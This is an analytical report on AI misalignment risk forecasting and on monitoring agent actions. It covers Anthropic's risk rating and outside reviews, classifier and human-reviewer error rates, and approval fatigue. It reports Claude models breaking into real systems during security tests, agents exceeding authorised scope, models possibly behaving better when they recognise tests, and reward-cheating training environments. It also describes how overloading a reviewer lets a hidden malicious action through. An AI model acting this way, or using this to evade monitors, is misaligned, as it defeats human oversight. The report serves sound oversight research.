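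Checking whether forecasts contradict one another is quicker than waiting for outcomes. If a model gives a 0.1% chance of a disaster in each of the next 12 months, the chance for the year cannot be above 1.2%, so a separate forecast of 5% for the year would reveal an error. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues tested AI forecasters this way in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) and found that models with fewer contradictions tended to have better Brier scores. But a model whose estimates are ten times too low on every question about the same disaster may still pass most of these checks.

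### How Anthropic reached a rating of "low"

Developers already base deployment decisions on forecasts of this kind. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether a model with powerful access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions and make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of AI safety research. The assessment mainly covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable model for internal use, both as they stood on July 15.

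Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating to reflect its uncertainty. Anthropic had earlier assessed the risk as very low but higher than for previous models.

The argument covers three kinds of misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers do not want. The first is misalignment that Anthropic has already observed. The other two are severe kinds that may exist but that Anthropic has not found. Pervasive misalignment would affect a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the expected catastrophic harm is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do if unchecked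 and by the chance that nobody stops it in time.

| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's view before countermeasures | Would Anthropic stop a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Known | It exists, but the expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

Anthropic adds two claims to cover what this calculation leaves out. It argues that its list of eight pathways to catastrophe is sufficient. These pathways include planting hidden flaws in code and copying a model to outside computers. It also considers the risk from people or models deliberately engineering misalignment to be low.

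Much of the table also depends on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine the checks used to evaluate and control them. If this is true, Anthropic's failure to find severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none. Otherwise, several entries become worse at once.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that, without covert capabilities, pervasive misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and a 40% chance of going unstopped if it does. The chance of both is 0.4%. With covert capabilities, the figures might be 5% and 90%, giving 4.5%. If there is a 10% chance that models have these capabilities, the combined figure is

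0.9 × 0.4% + 0.1 × 4.5% ≈ 0.8%

The unlikely case doubles the estimate and accounts for more than half of it.

Four lines of evidence support the claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately misaligned ones, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Anthropic words the individual conclusions more cautiously, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if they are independent. Suppose the initial chance of misalignment is 20%, and each line of evidence cuts the odds by a factor of three. Four independent lines reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four rest on the same observation, that nobody has caught a model behaving very badly, the chance falls only to about 8%.

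A forecast's reliability also depends on how thoroughly people have searched for past cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that its first search found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during security tests but missed a fourth.

Anthropic's case for stopping reversible harm inside the company is that a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them where monitors could see, so Anthropic would probably catch at least one and respond. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of being caught, ten attempts would give a 97% chance of catching at least one, compared with 30% for a single attempt. The argument is therefore weakest for a model that misbehaves only in a rare situation.

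An irreversible action can also cause harm before anyone responds, and Anthropic handles such threats separately. It expects them mainly to involve a model copying itself outside the company or running unsupervised inside it, and thinks it would probably stop either before catastrophic harm occurred. For context-dependent misalignment, Anthropic relies partly on its view that causing a catastrophe would require a model to get more things right than current models can.

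### What outside reviewers made of it

In October 2026, three researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, published a review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

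The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. The internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these made the reviewers think that monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In March, METR (2026) raised a related concern about an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It doubted that the company's alignment assessment was sensitive enough, because a model that recognised the tests might behave better in them. Anthropic lists this possibility among the August report's limitations, along with undetected covert capabilities and sudden changes as models grow.

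METR and Anthropic agree on the rating, but for different reasons. Limited capability, by definition, would not carry over to a more capable successor, though good alignment might. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much greater access to company data, covers the separate danger of AI speeding up its own development. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A forecast that relies on limited capabilities may therefore need revising with each new model, long before anyone can score the previous forecast.

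Waiting for a catastrophe would be a poor way to check the rating, because a year without one is almost as likely if the annual risk is 1% as if it is 0.1%. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR argues more broadly that companies' safety claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and that good results on alignment benchmarks may show only that training taught a model to do well on them. Cotra wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more of the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it.

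## Why do monitors for rare dangerous actions raise so many false alarms?

A firm that cannot forecast its agents' serious mistakes can still use a monitor to stop them as they happen. But because such mistakes are so rare, nearly all of the monitor's alarms will be false.

Suppose the firm in the running example installs a monitor that catches 90% of serious mistakes and wrongly flags 0.4% of all other actions. On average, it catches 4.5 of the year's five serious mistakes. It also flags 0.4% of the other 999,995 actions, or about 4,000 false alarms. Whoever checks the alarms will see about 11 a day, and only one in 890 will be real.

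### How the base rate determines precision

The general formula comes from Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. If b is the base rate, d is the share of harmful actions that the monitor catches and f is its false positive rate, then

precision = bd/(bd + (1 − b)f)

The numerator is the share of all actions that are both harmful and flagged. The denominator is the share that the monitor flags for any reason. For the firm, this gives

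(0.000005 × 0.9)/(0.000005 × 0.9 + 0.999995 × 0.004) ≈ 0.11%

The same rule is simpler in terms of odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that an action is a serious mistake by d/f. Here d/f is 225, which is strong evidence by most standards. But the odds start at 1 to 200,000, so an alarm raises them only to about 1 to 890.

Catching more of the mistakes hardly helps. Even if the monitor caught all five, an alarm would multiply the odds that an action was a mistake by only 250. Lowering the false positive rate helps far more. For half its alarms to be real, the firm's monitor could wrongly flag at most about one in 222,000 harmless actions.

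If the firm could pick out its 100 rare consequential decisions and monitor only those, the same error rates would produce 4.5 real alarms and less than one false alarm a year. But the monitor would probably do worse on these decisions, because a risky decision that an agent gets right can look much like one it gets wrong. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured this effect for a detector of agents that an attacker has taken over. The detector gave a random attack a higher score than a random harmless run about 88% of the time. When 2% of runs were attacks, 11.7% of its alarms were real if the harmless runs were ordinary, but only 3.9% were real if the harmless runs were all hard to tell from attacks. With a mixture of both kinds of harmless run, 7.6% of alarms were real, and this share fell to 0.4% when one run in 1,000 was an attack.

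Tests often hide how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use, because researchers fill them with failures. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), 144 of 165 test runs were failures, and at least 97% of the alarms were real. At a setting that caught 63% of failures and wrongly flagged 10% of good runs, 25% of the same detector's alarms would be real if one run in 20 failed, and 6% if one in 100 did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, calculates the share of alarms that would be real if harmful behaviour were about as common as expected in use.

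### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. The installation logged 1,000,000 audit records a day. Axelsson assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records, so one record in 50,000 belonged to an intrusion, which is four times the firm's rate of serious mistakes.

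| Intrusions detected | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 66% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 58% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |

Missing 30% of intrusions lowers precision by only eight percentage points, while a hundredfold rise in the false positive rate makes the alarms almost useless. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limited how useful a detector could be. He doubted that existing detectors could reach a false positive rate of one in 100,000 while catching at least half of intrusions.

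The argument depends partly on how people react to false alarms, which nobody had tested in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a longer version published in 2000, Axelsson drew on research into power stations, paper mills and large ships. This research suggested that most operators would have lost faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false. Axelsson thought a security officer would learn to ignore alarms after a long run of false ones, even with time to investigate every alarm.

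Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026. Automated monitors checked its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn, for faults such as rewards that models could earn by cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), human reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These faults were not rare, as Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using during a month-long review that spring.

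Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers would log more activity without attracting proportionately more intrusions. The firm would have the same problem if its agents took on more routine work, since doubling the harmless actions would double the false alarms without adding any real ones.

### What moving the threshold can do

Many monitors give each action a score and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms, but it also makes the monitor miss more mistakes.

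The table below shows the choices in between, assuming that the scores of harmless actions and serious mistakes follow two bell curves of the same width, spaced to match the firm's original error rates.

| False positive rate | False alarms a year | Mistakes caught, out of 5 | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40,000 | 4.9 | 0.01% |
| 0.4% | 4,000 | 4.5 | 0.1% |
| 0.04% | 400 | 3.6 | 0.9% |
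| 0.004% | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 0.0004% | 4 | 1.5 | 27% |

Even with the threshold so high that the monitor misses more than two-thirds of the mistakes, most of its alarms are false. To reduce missed mistakes and false alarms at once, the firm would need a monitor that better distinguishes mistakes from other actions.

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that some monitors produce only a few distinct scores, which limits the choice of threshold. If 1% of harmless runs get the highest possible score, any threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 1%.

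A monitor with very low precision can still be worth running if its alarms are cheap to check. Suppose again that a serious mistake costs $1 million. Going from 40 false alarms a year to 400 catches about 1.1 more mistakes, so it is worthwhile if each extra alarm costs less than about $3,100 to check. Going from 400 to 4,000 is worthwhile only if each extra check costs less than about $250, and going from 4,000 to 40,000 only if it costs less than about $12. These figures assume that the checker always recognises a real mistake, which is optimistic for someone who has just dismissed several hundred false alarms.

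The harm from a false alarm also depends on who handles it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks an agent's actions in place of the user. The agent handles a blocked action itself, usually by finding another way to do the job. A false alarm therefore typically leads to one retry, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Where people have to handle the alarms, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends setting the threshold by how many they can handle.

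### Adding a second stage

A better way to cut false alarms is to recheck each alarm with a slower, more careful monitor, as auto mode does. A fast filter answers yes or no on each action it reads and errs on the side of blocking. Only flagged actions go to a second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the filter alone and for the whole system.

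| | Harmless actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage dismissed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, but also about 11% of its correct ones. At these rates, the firm's false alarms would fall from 85,000 to 4,000 a year, and the mistakes it catches would fall from about 4.7 to 4.2.

Raising the filter's threshold to get the same reduction would have missed many more dangerous actions. If its scores followed the bell curves described above, a filter strict enough to block only 0.4% of harmless actions would catch about 59% of dangerous ones, compared with 83% for the two stages together. The second stage does better because it reasons about the same evidence and so extracts more from it. It also works with a higher base rate of dangerous actions, since the filter has already removed most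 of the harmless ones, and it is practical to run because it reviews so few actions.

A second stage can't catch anything the filter has let through, so Anthropic tuned the filter to miss as little as possible. The second stage also helps less if both stages tend to make the same mistakes. If it flags the same harmless actions as the filter, it will clear few of the false alarms.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

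In 2026, Anthropic used two stages on a far larger scale to search its records for cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, July 2026) described a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents involving six runs.

It missed the fourth because it had never collected the set of transcripts that contained it, even though the models in that set also had internet access. Anthropic came across the set in August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine. Changing the threshold could not have prevented this miss, because nothing had read the transcript. A false negative rate measured on the 141,006 runs would not have counted this miss either.

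Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and reported the results in September. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. The search found the same four incidents, which took place across seven runs, and no others as severe.

Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The first stage raised that rate roughly fiftyfold, but only to one relevant transcript in 1.3 million. If the second stage had wrongly flagged 0.4% of the transcripts it read, it would have produced about 37,000 false alarms. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts Claude flagged, so Claude's precision is unknown.

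Finding the four known incidents again is a useful but weak check on the method. A search that missed half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four. The four also came from tests built by the same outside company, so a search that found one was likely to find the rest.

False alarms also help explain why Anthropic had to search old records. Two of its monitors, the auto-mode classifier and a set of classifiers for cyberattacks, were not running during the tests. The company leaves them off in cybersecurity evaluations because they flag so much, as expected when the model's assigned task is to break into a simulated computer. When Anthropic later ran the cyberattack classifiers on the first three incidents, they flagged more than 40% of the model's turns in each, including many before it reached the internet. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of the model's actions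 in one incident, 55% in another and 7% in the third.

### How scarcity blurs a monitor's own error rates

The precision formula uses both the false positive rate and the false negative rate, but the false negative rate is hard to measure because dangerous actions are rare. Anthropic measured auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, so the true rate is probably between 0.3% and 0.5%. The 17% false negative rate came from only 52 dangerous actions, of which auto mode missed about nine, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. At the firm, auto mode would miss one serious mistake every two years at the low end of that range and three at the high end.

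Anthropic explains that the set of dangerous actions is small because each example requires Claude to attempt something dangerous in a real session and someone to capture and label it. Measuring a 17% miss rate to within five percentage points would take about 220 such actions, which the firm's agents would need more than 40 years to produce. Even if the monitor caught all five mistakes in a year, its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%.

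The 52 actions may also be unrepresentative. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. If those actions are also harder for a classifier to recognise, the true miss rate is higher than the rate in the sample.

Developers can get larger samples by inventing dangerous actions, but then they measure how often a monitor misses invented actions rather than real ones. Auto mode missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside an organisation. In August, Anthropic reported that auto mode had missed 11% of the obviously dangerous commands planted in a study and, after improvements, 7% of synthetic attacks. The company warned that the 7% was not an estimate of the miss rate in real traffic.

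### Why one test found 17% misses and another 81%

The highest published miss rate for auto mode comes from a test of ambiguous instructions. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests for routine computer maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a faulty service. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many things they might affect and how much damage a mistake could do. A fixed rule determined which files, jobs or services the agent was allowed to touch for each request. An AI judge applied the rule to the agent's actions, and a human checker agreed with the judge on 44 of 50.

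The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that exceeded its authority, auto mode allowed 115, or 81%. The 95% range is 74% to 87%, adjusted because actions from the same request are related. This does not overlap with the range for Anthropic's 17%, so chance alone can't explain the gap.

Part of the 81% miss rate comes from actions that the classifier never judged, because auto mode lets some routine kinds of action through without running the classifier. Of the 253 actions, 93 were of those kinds. Among the 160 that the classifier did read, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones, which is the better measure of how well it works. The 81% is the better guide to what a user would experience.

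Most of the gap remains, and Ji and colleagues attribute it to the difference in the work. Anthropic's 52 cases arose by accident in ordinary sessions, and a person had recognised that something was wrong in each one. The 128 requests were designed to put permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Ji and colleagues therefore say that the two rates are not directly comparable and that theirs does not show a flaw in Anthropic's measurement.

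A follow-up, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), suggests that many of the misses involved rules the agents had never been given, and so were not really errors of judgment. It tested Claude Code and two other coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, on the same 128 requests. The agents' permission checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the unauthorised actions, but 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one case, a user asked the agent to delete old files without saying whose. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, and the checker approved deleting someone else's.

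When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checkers missed 8% to 26% of the same actions and blocked fewer permitted ones. A stronger checker model did not reliably help. In Claude Code, it cut the misses from 10 of 24 to one, but only because it refused to give a verdict, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

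The blocking rates show how much a block reveals in each setting. The two rows for Yang and colleagues cover Claude Code only.

| Test | Unauthorised or dangerous actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked | Odds of a real problem after a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real sessions | 83% | 0.4% | About 200 times higher |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 19% | 20% | About the same |
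| Yang and colleagues, same requests | 33% | 42% | Slightly lower |
| Yang and colleagues, rules stated | 92% | 2% | About 50 times higher |

On the ambiguous requests, auto mode blocked permitted and forbidden actions about equally often, so a block was almost no evidence that an action was forbidden. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier was more cautious where mistakes could do more damage, but no better at telling the two kinds of action apart. Its miss rate fell from 88% to 75%, while the share of permitted actions it blocked rose from 9% to 35%. The firm's calculation assumed that an alarm multiplies the odds of a serious mistake by 225. If the firm's rare, consequential decisions are as ambiguous as these requests, the true multiplier for them could be close to one.

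These tests have small samples too. Yang and colleagues had only 24 unauthorised actions from Claude Code, and its checker missed 13, 10 and 16 of them when it judged the same set three times. The added rules also came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which a real user's instructions rarely are. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with those rules in the requests, they proposed no unauthorised actions, so the researchers could not measure how many the checkers would have caught.

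## How well do people catch a rare dangerous action among routine ones?

The firm's monitor raises about 11 alarms a day, and only one in 890 is real. The calculations so far assume that whoever checks the alarms always recognises a serious mistake. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, and their results suggest that a reviewer would miss many serious mistakes.

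### Attention fades during a long watch

During the Second World War, British aircrew on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more as the watch went on. At the Royal Air Force's request, the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Observers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a clock face in small, regular jumps, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, their accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly. In later experiments, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

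Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count this decline among the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, although its cause remains unsettled. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, demand more evidence before they report one, or stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, think no single explanation will cover every case. They also recount Mackworth's finding that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

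Checking an agent's actions is more varied than watching a pointer. In some complex tasks with many displays, attention hardly declined over several hours, though people still missed signals throughout. Fatigue may therefore explain only some of what a reviewer misses.

### Rare targets are easier to miss

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts a 2005 study in which Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search artificial baggage images for dangerous items. People missed 7% of the items when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

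*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could generally distinguish targets from other items just as well when targets were rare, but they needed much more evidence before saying one was present. Radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller than the average across studies.

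Demanding more evidence is sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how dangerous each action looks, and that the impressions of harmless and dangerous actions follow two bell curves whose averages are d standard deviations apart. If b is the base rate of dangerous actions, the reviewer makes the fewest mistakes by rejecting only actions that look more dangerous than the average harmless one by at least

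d/2 + ln((1 − b)/b)/d

standard deviations. The table uses a d of 3.

| Base rate of dangerous actions | Dangerous actions the reviewer would miss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7% |
| 1 in 20 | 30% |
| 1 in 100 | 51% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 79% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 99.5% |

At the firm's base rate of one in 200,000, this reviewer would approve almost everything and would very rarely be wrong. The strategy is bad only because approving a dangerous action costs so much more than rejecting a harmless one. If those errors cost $1 million and $5, the reviewer should reject any action that looks more like a dangerous one than a harmless one, and would then miss only 7% of dangerous actions. But the reviewer would also reject about 67,000 harmless actions a year, and few people would keep doing that.

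Rarity also seems to affect detection separately for each type of target. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes an airport-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often catches agents requesting too much access might therefore still overlook an unusual deletion.

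The effect is not universal. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rarer lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect when experimenters told people after every answer whether they were right, probably because this kept reminding them how rare targets were. In some experiments, people who sorted ambiguous items without feedback instead began to count milder examples as members of the rare category. A reviewer of ambiguous actions could therefore become too strict instead of too lenient. But someone who approves an agent's action usually sees the work continue without trouble, which may act much like being told the answer was right.

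### People lean on automated checks

A reviewer who works alongside a monitor may also search less carefully. *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with a computer that watched the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports that the students without this help did better than those whose computer was very reliable but not perfect.

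The aid could lead students to overlook problems it had not mentioned or to follow incorrect advice. *Automation*, an abstract of the research, attributes at least the overlooked problems to the aid, because students without it faced the same events. The aid modestly improved performance on events where it worked properly, so a firm that judged such an aid by its ordinary results would conclude that it helped.

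The participants were students in a simulator, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people who supervise agents for a living. But even a moderate effect changes how much a firm can expect a reviewer to add to a monitor. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of serious mistakes, and a reviewer working alone would catch 60%. If their errors were independent, together they would miss 4%. If the reviewer relaxed and caught only 20% of what the monitor missed, they would miss 8%, which is still better than the monitor's 10% alone but twice what the firm had planned for.

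### What 1,053 testers approved

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its own monitor with people. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with auto mode's verdicts on the same commands.

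| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers were less likely to catch the commands that auto mode missed (5%) than those it blocked (about 15%), so having a tester check everything auto mode allowed would have raised the total blocked only to 89.6%.

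Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. This fits the research on long watches, but testers already approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the start, so tiredness can't be the main problem. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group, or whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If careless testers clicked through more prompts, part of the drop comes from their larger share of the later group rather than from tiredness.

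Anthropic also hasn't published the list of commands, the vendor's name, the testers' pay or how many ordinary commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions. The last omission matters most, because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%. Such indiscriminate blocking is unlikely to explain auto mode's score, since its false positive rate was 0.4% in March, but that rate came from a different set of actions.

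The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer might look harder at a command that could erase a real customer database. But knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study mostly measured whether people were paying attention. It is a poor guide to how well people catch ambiguous actions, which auto mode handled badly in the test by Ji and colleagues.

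Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the same announcement as the new default, where it also reported that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The software developer Simon Willison accepted that constant approval requests wear people down. But he noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

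The company also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures do not show which mode had more harmful sessions overall, because the safety systems may have flagged the two modes at different rates. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, for example, there would be about 6.3 harmful flagged sessions per 10,000 with manual approval and 7.2 per 10,000 in auto mode, which would reverse the result. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen differently for risky work.

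Manual approval often leaves many actions unreviewed. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had created a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 62% had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Approval fatigue can lead people to remove prompts as well as stop reading them.

### When more review catches less

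If each review uses up some of the reviewer's attention, sending more actions for approval could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%.

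Turan applied this to 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Of the 125, 83 needed approval or should have been blocked. An AI model scored each action's risk, and actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. A dangerous action could therefore get through because its score was too low or because the reviewer was tired.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are sent |
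|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

We can use the same formula to estimate what could happen at the firm if one reviewer with a capacity of 25 checks all the alarms, starts each day fresh, and is equally likely to meet a serious mistake at any point in the day. The alarm rates below are those of the firm's monitor at different thresholds.

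| Alarms a day | Mistakes flagged, out of 5 a year | Share of those that the reviewer catches | Mistakes stopped a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 100% | 3.6 |
| 11 | 4.5 | 100% | 4.5 |
| 110 | 4.9 | 52% | 2.6 |
| 2,740 (every action) | 5 | 21% | 1.1 |

When alarms rise from 11 to 110 a day, the monitor flags slightly more mistakes, but the reviewer stops far fewer because a real mistake may arrive late in the day, after dozens of false alarms. If the actions could wait, the firm could avoid much of this drop by having the reviewer read the most suspicious ones first.

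Turan says the fatigue curve is an assumption that nobody fitted to real people, and the decline in the model follows directly from it. The curve is also optimistic, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands even near the start of a session, less than Turan's reviewer catches when exhausted. If the firm's reviewer caught 17% of real mistakes in the first 50 alarms of the day and 5% after that, they would stop about 0.8 mistakes a year at 11 alarms a day and about 0.5 at 110. More alarms would still mean fewer mistakes stopped, but the larger problem would be how few the reviewer caught at any workload.

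An attacker could also deliberately tire the reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In Turan's simulation with a capacity of 25, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions for review let the malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. A policy that sent only 26% for review stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. By about 250 harmless actions, both policies failed equally often.

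### The case for fewer, larger decisions

People may approve prompts carelessly because nearly all prompts are trivial. They might take much more care if they had only a few decisions to make and those decisions obviously mattered. If so, these experiments are evidence of a badly designed job more than of a human limitation. There is some support for this in how Claude Code users behave. They reject plans far more often than permission prompts, and they could hardly reject so many plans without reading them.

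Still, users may reject a safe plan because they want a different design or a smaller change, and Anthropic has not reported how often people notice a dangerous step in a plan. Plans also leave out what an agent improvises later, such as publishing a report on a public site after an upload fails. Yet experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do, according to research cited by Mitchell and colleagues.

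Higher stakes seem to help somewhat. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward, though rarity had a stronger influence than reward when the two conflicted. But caring about the result does not fully make up for seeing thousands of harmless cases. The wartime radar observers knew what a missed submarine could do, and radiologists and security officers are subject to the effect despite the importance of their work.

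The objection is much stronger for decisions that a firm can identify in advance. If the firm sent a reviewer only its 100 rare consequential decisions, about two would arrive each week, and one in 20 would be a mistake. At that base rate, even a reviewer who tried only to be right as often as possible would miss 30% of mistakes instead of 99.5%, and one who gave proper weight to the harm a miss could do would miss fewer. The reviewer would also have no long watch to keep and little reason to tire. Research on attention therefore gives the firm a strong reason not to rely on people to find these decisions among a million routine actions, but little reason to take the decisions away from people once it has identified them.

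### Planted test cases and other remedies

Slowing people down is less effective than it sounds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding friction at important moments, rotating reviewers and teaching them to recognise fatigue. Breaks have good support from research on long watches, but laboratory results on enforced delays are mixed. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to stop people missing rare targets, including making them wait before answering and showing them the areas they had not yet searched. Having two people search has worked in some studies but not in others.

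Changing the question people are asked is more promising. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people missed far fewer rare targets when they picked the item that most resembled a target, whether or not one was present. A firm could similarly ask a reviewer to choose the riskiest of 20 actions. But someone would then have to decide whether to block that action, and Becker and colleagues report that the tendency to miss rare targets returned when researchers added a similar yes-or-no question.

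Limiting the number of prompts would protect the reviewer's attention and, based on Turan's model, could improve safety. How much it helps depends on how well the monitor chooses which actions to show. A limit may not be enough by itself, since Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even when they had seen few prompts. Reviewers probably also need some reason to expect that the next prompt could show a dangerous action.

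Planted test cases can provide that reason. Many countries require airports to insert fake images of guns or explosives into the X-rays of passengers' bags. If a screener spots one, the system immediately identifies it as a test, and screeners who miss too many have to retrain. Anthropic's study shows that the same approach is technically simple for agents, because changing only the text of a prompt creates no danger.

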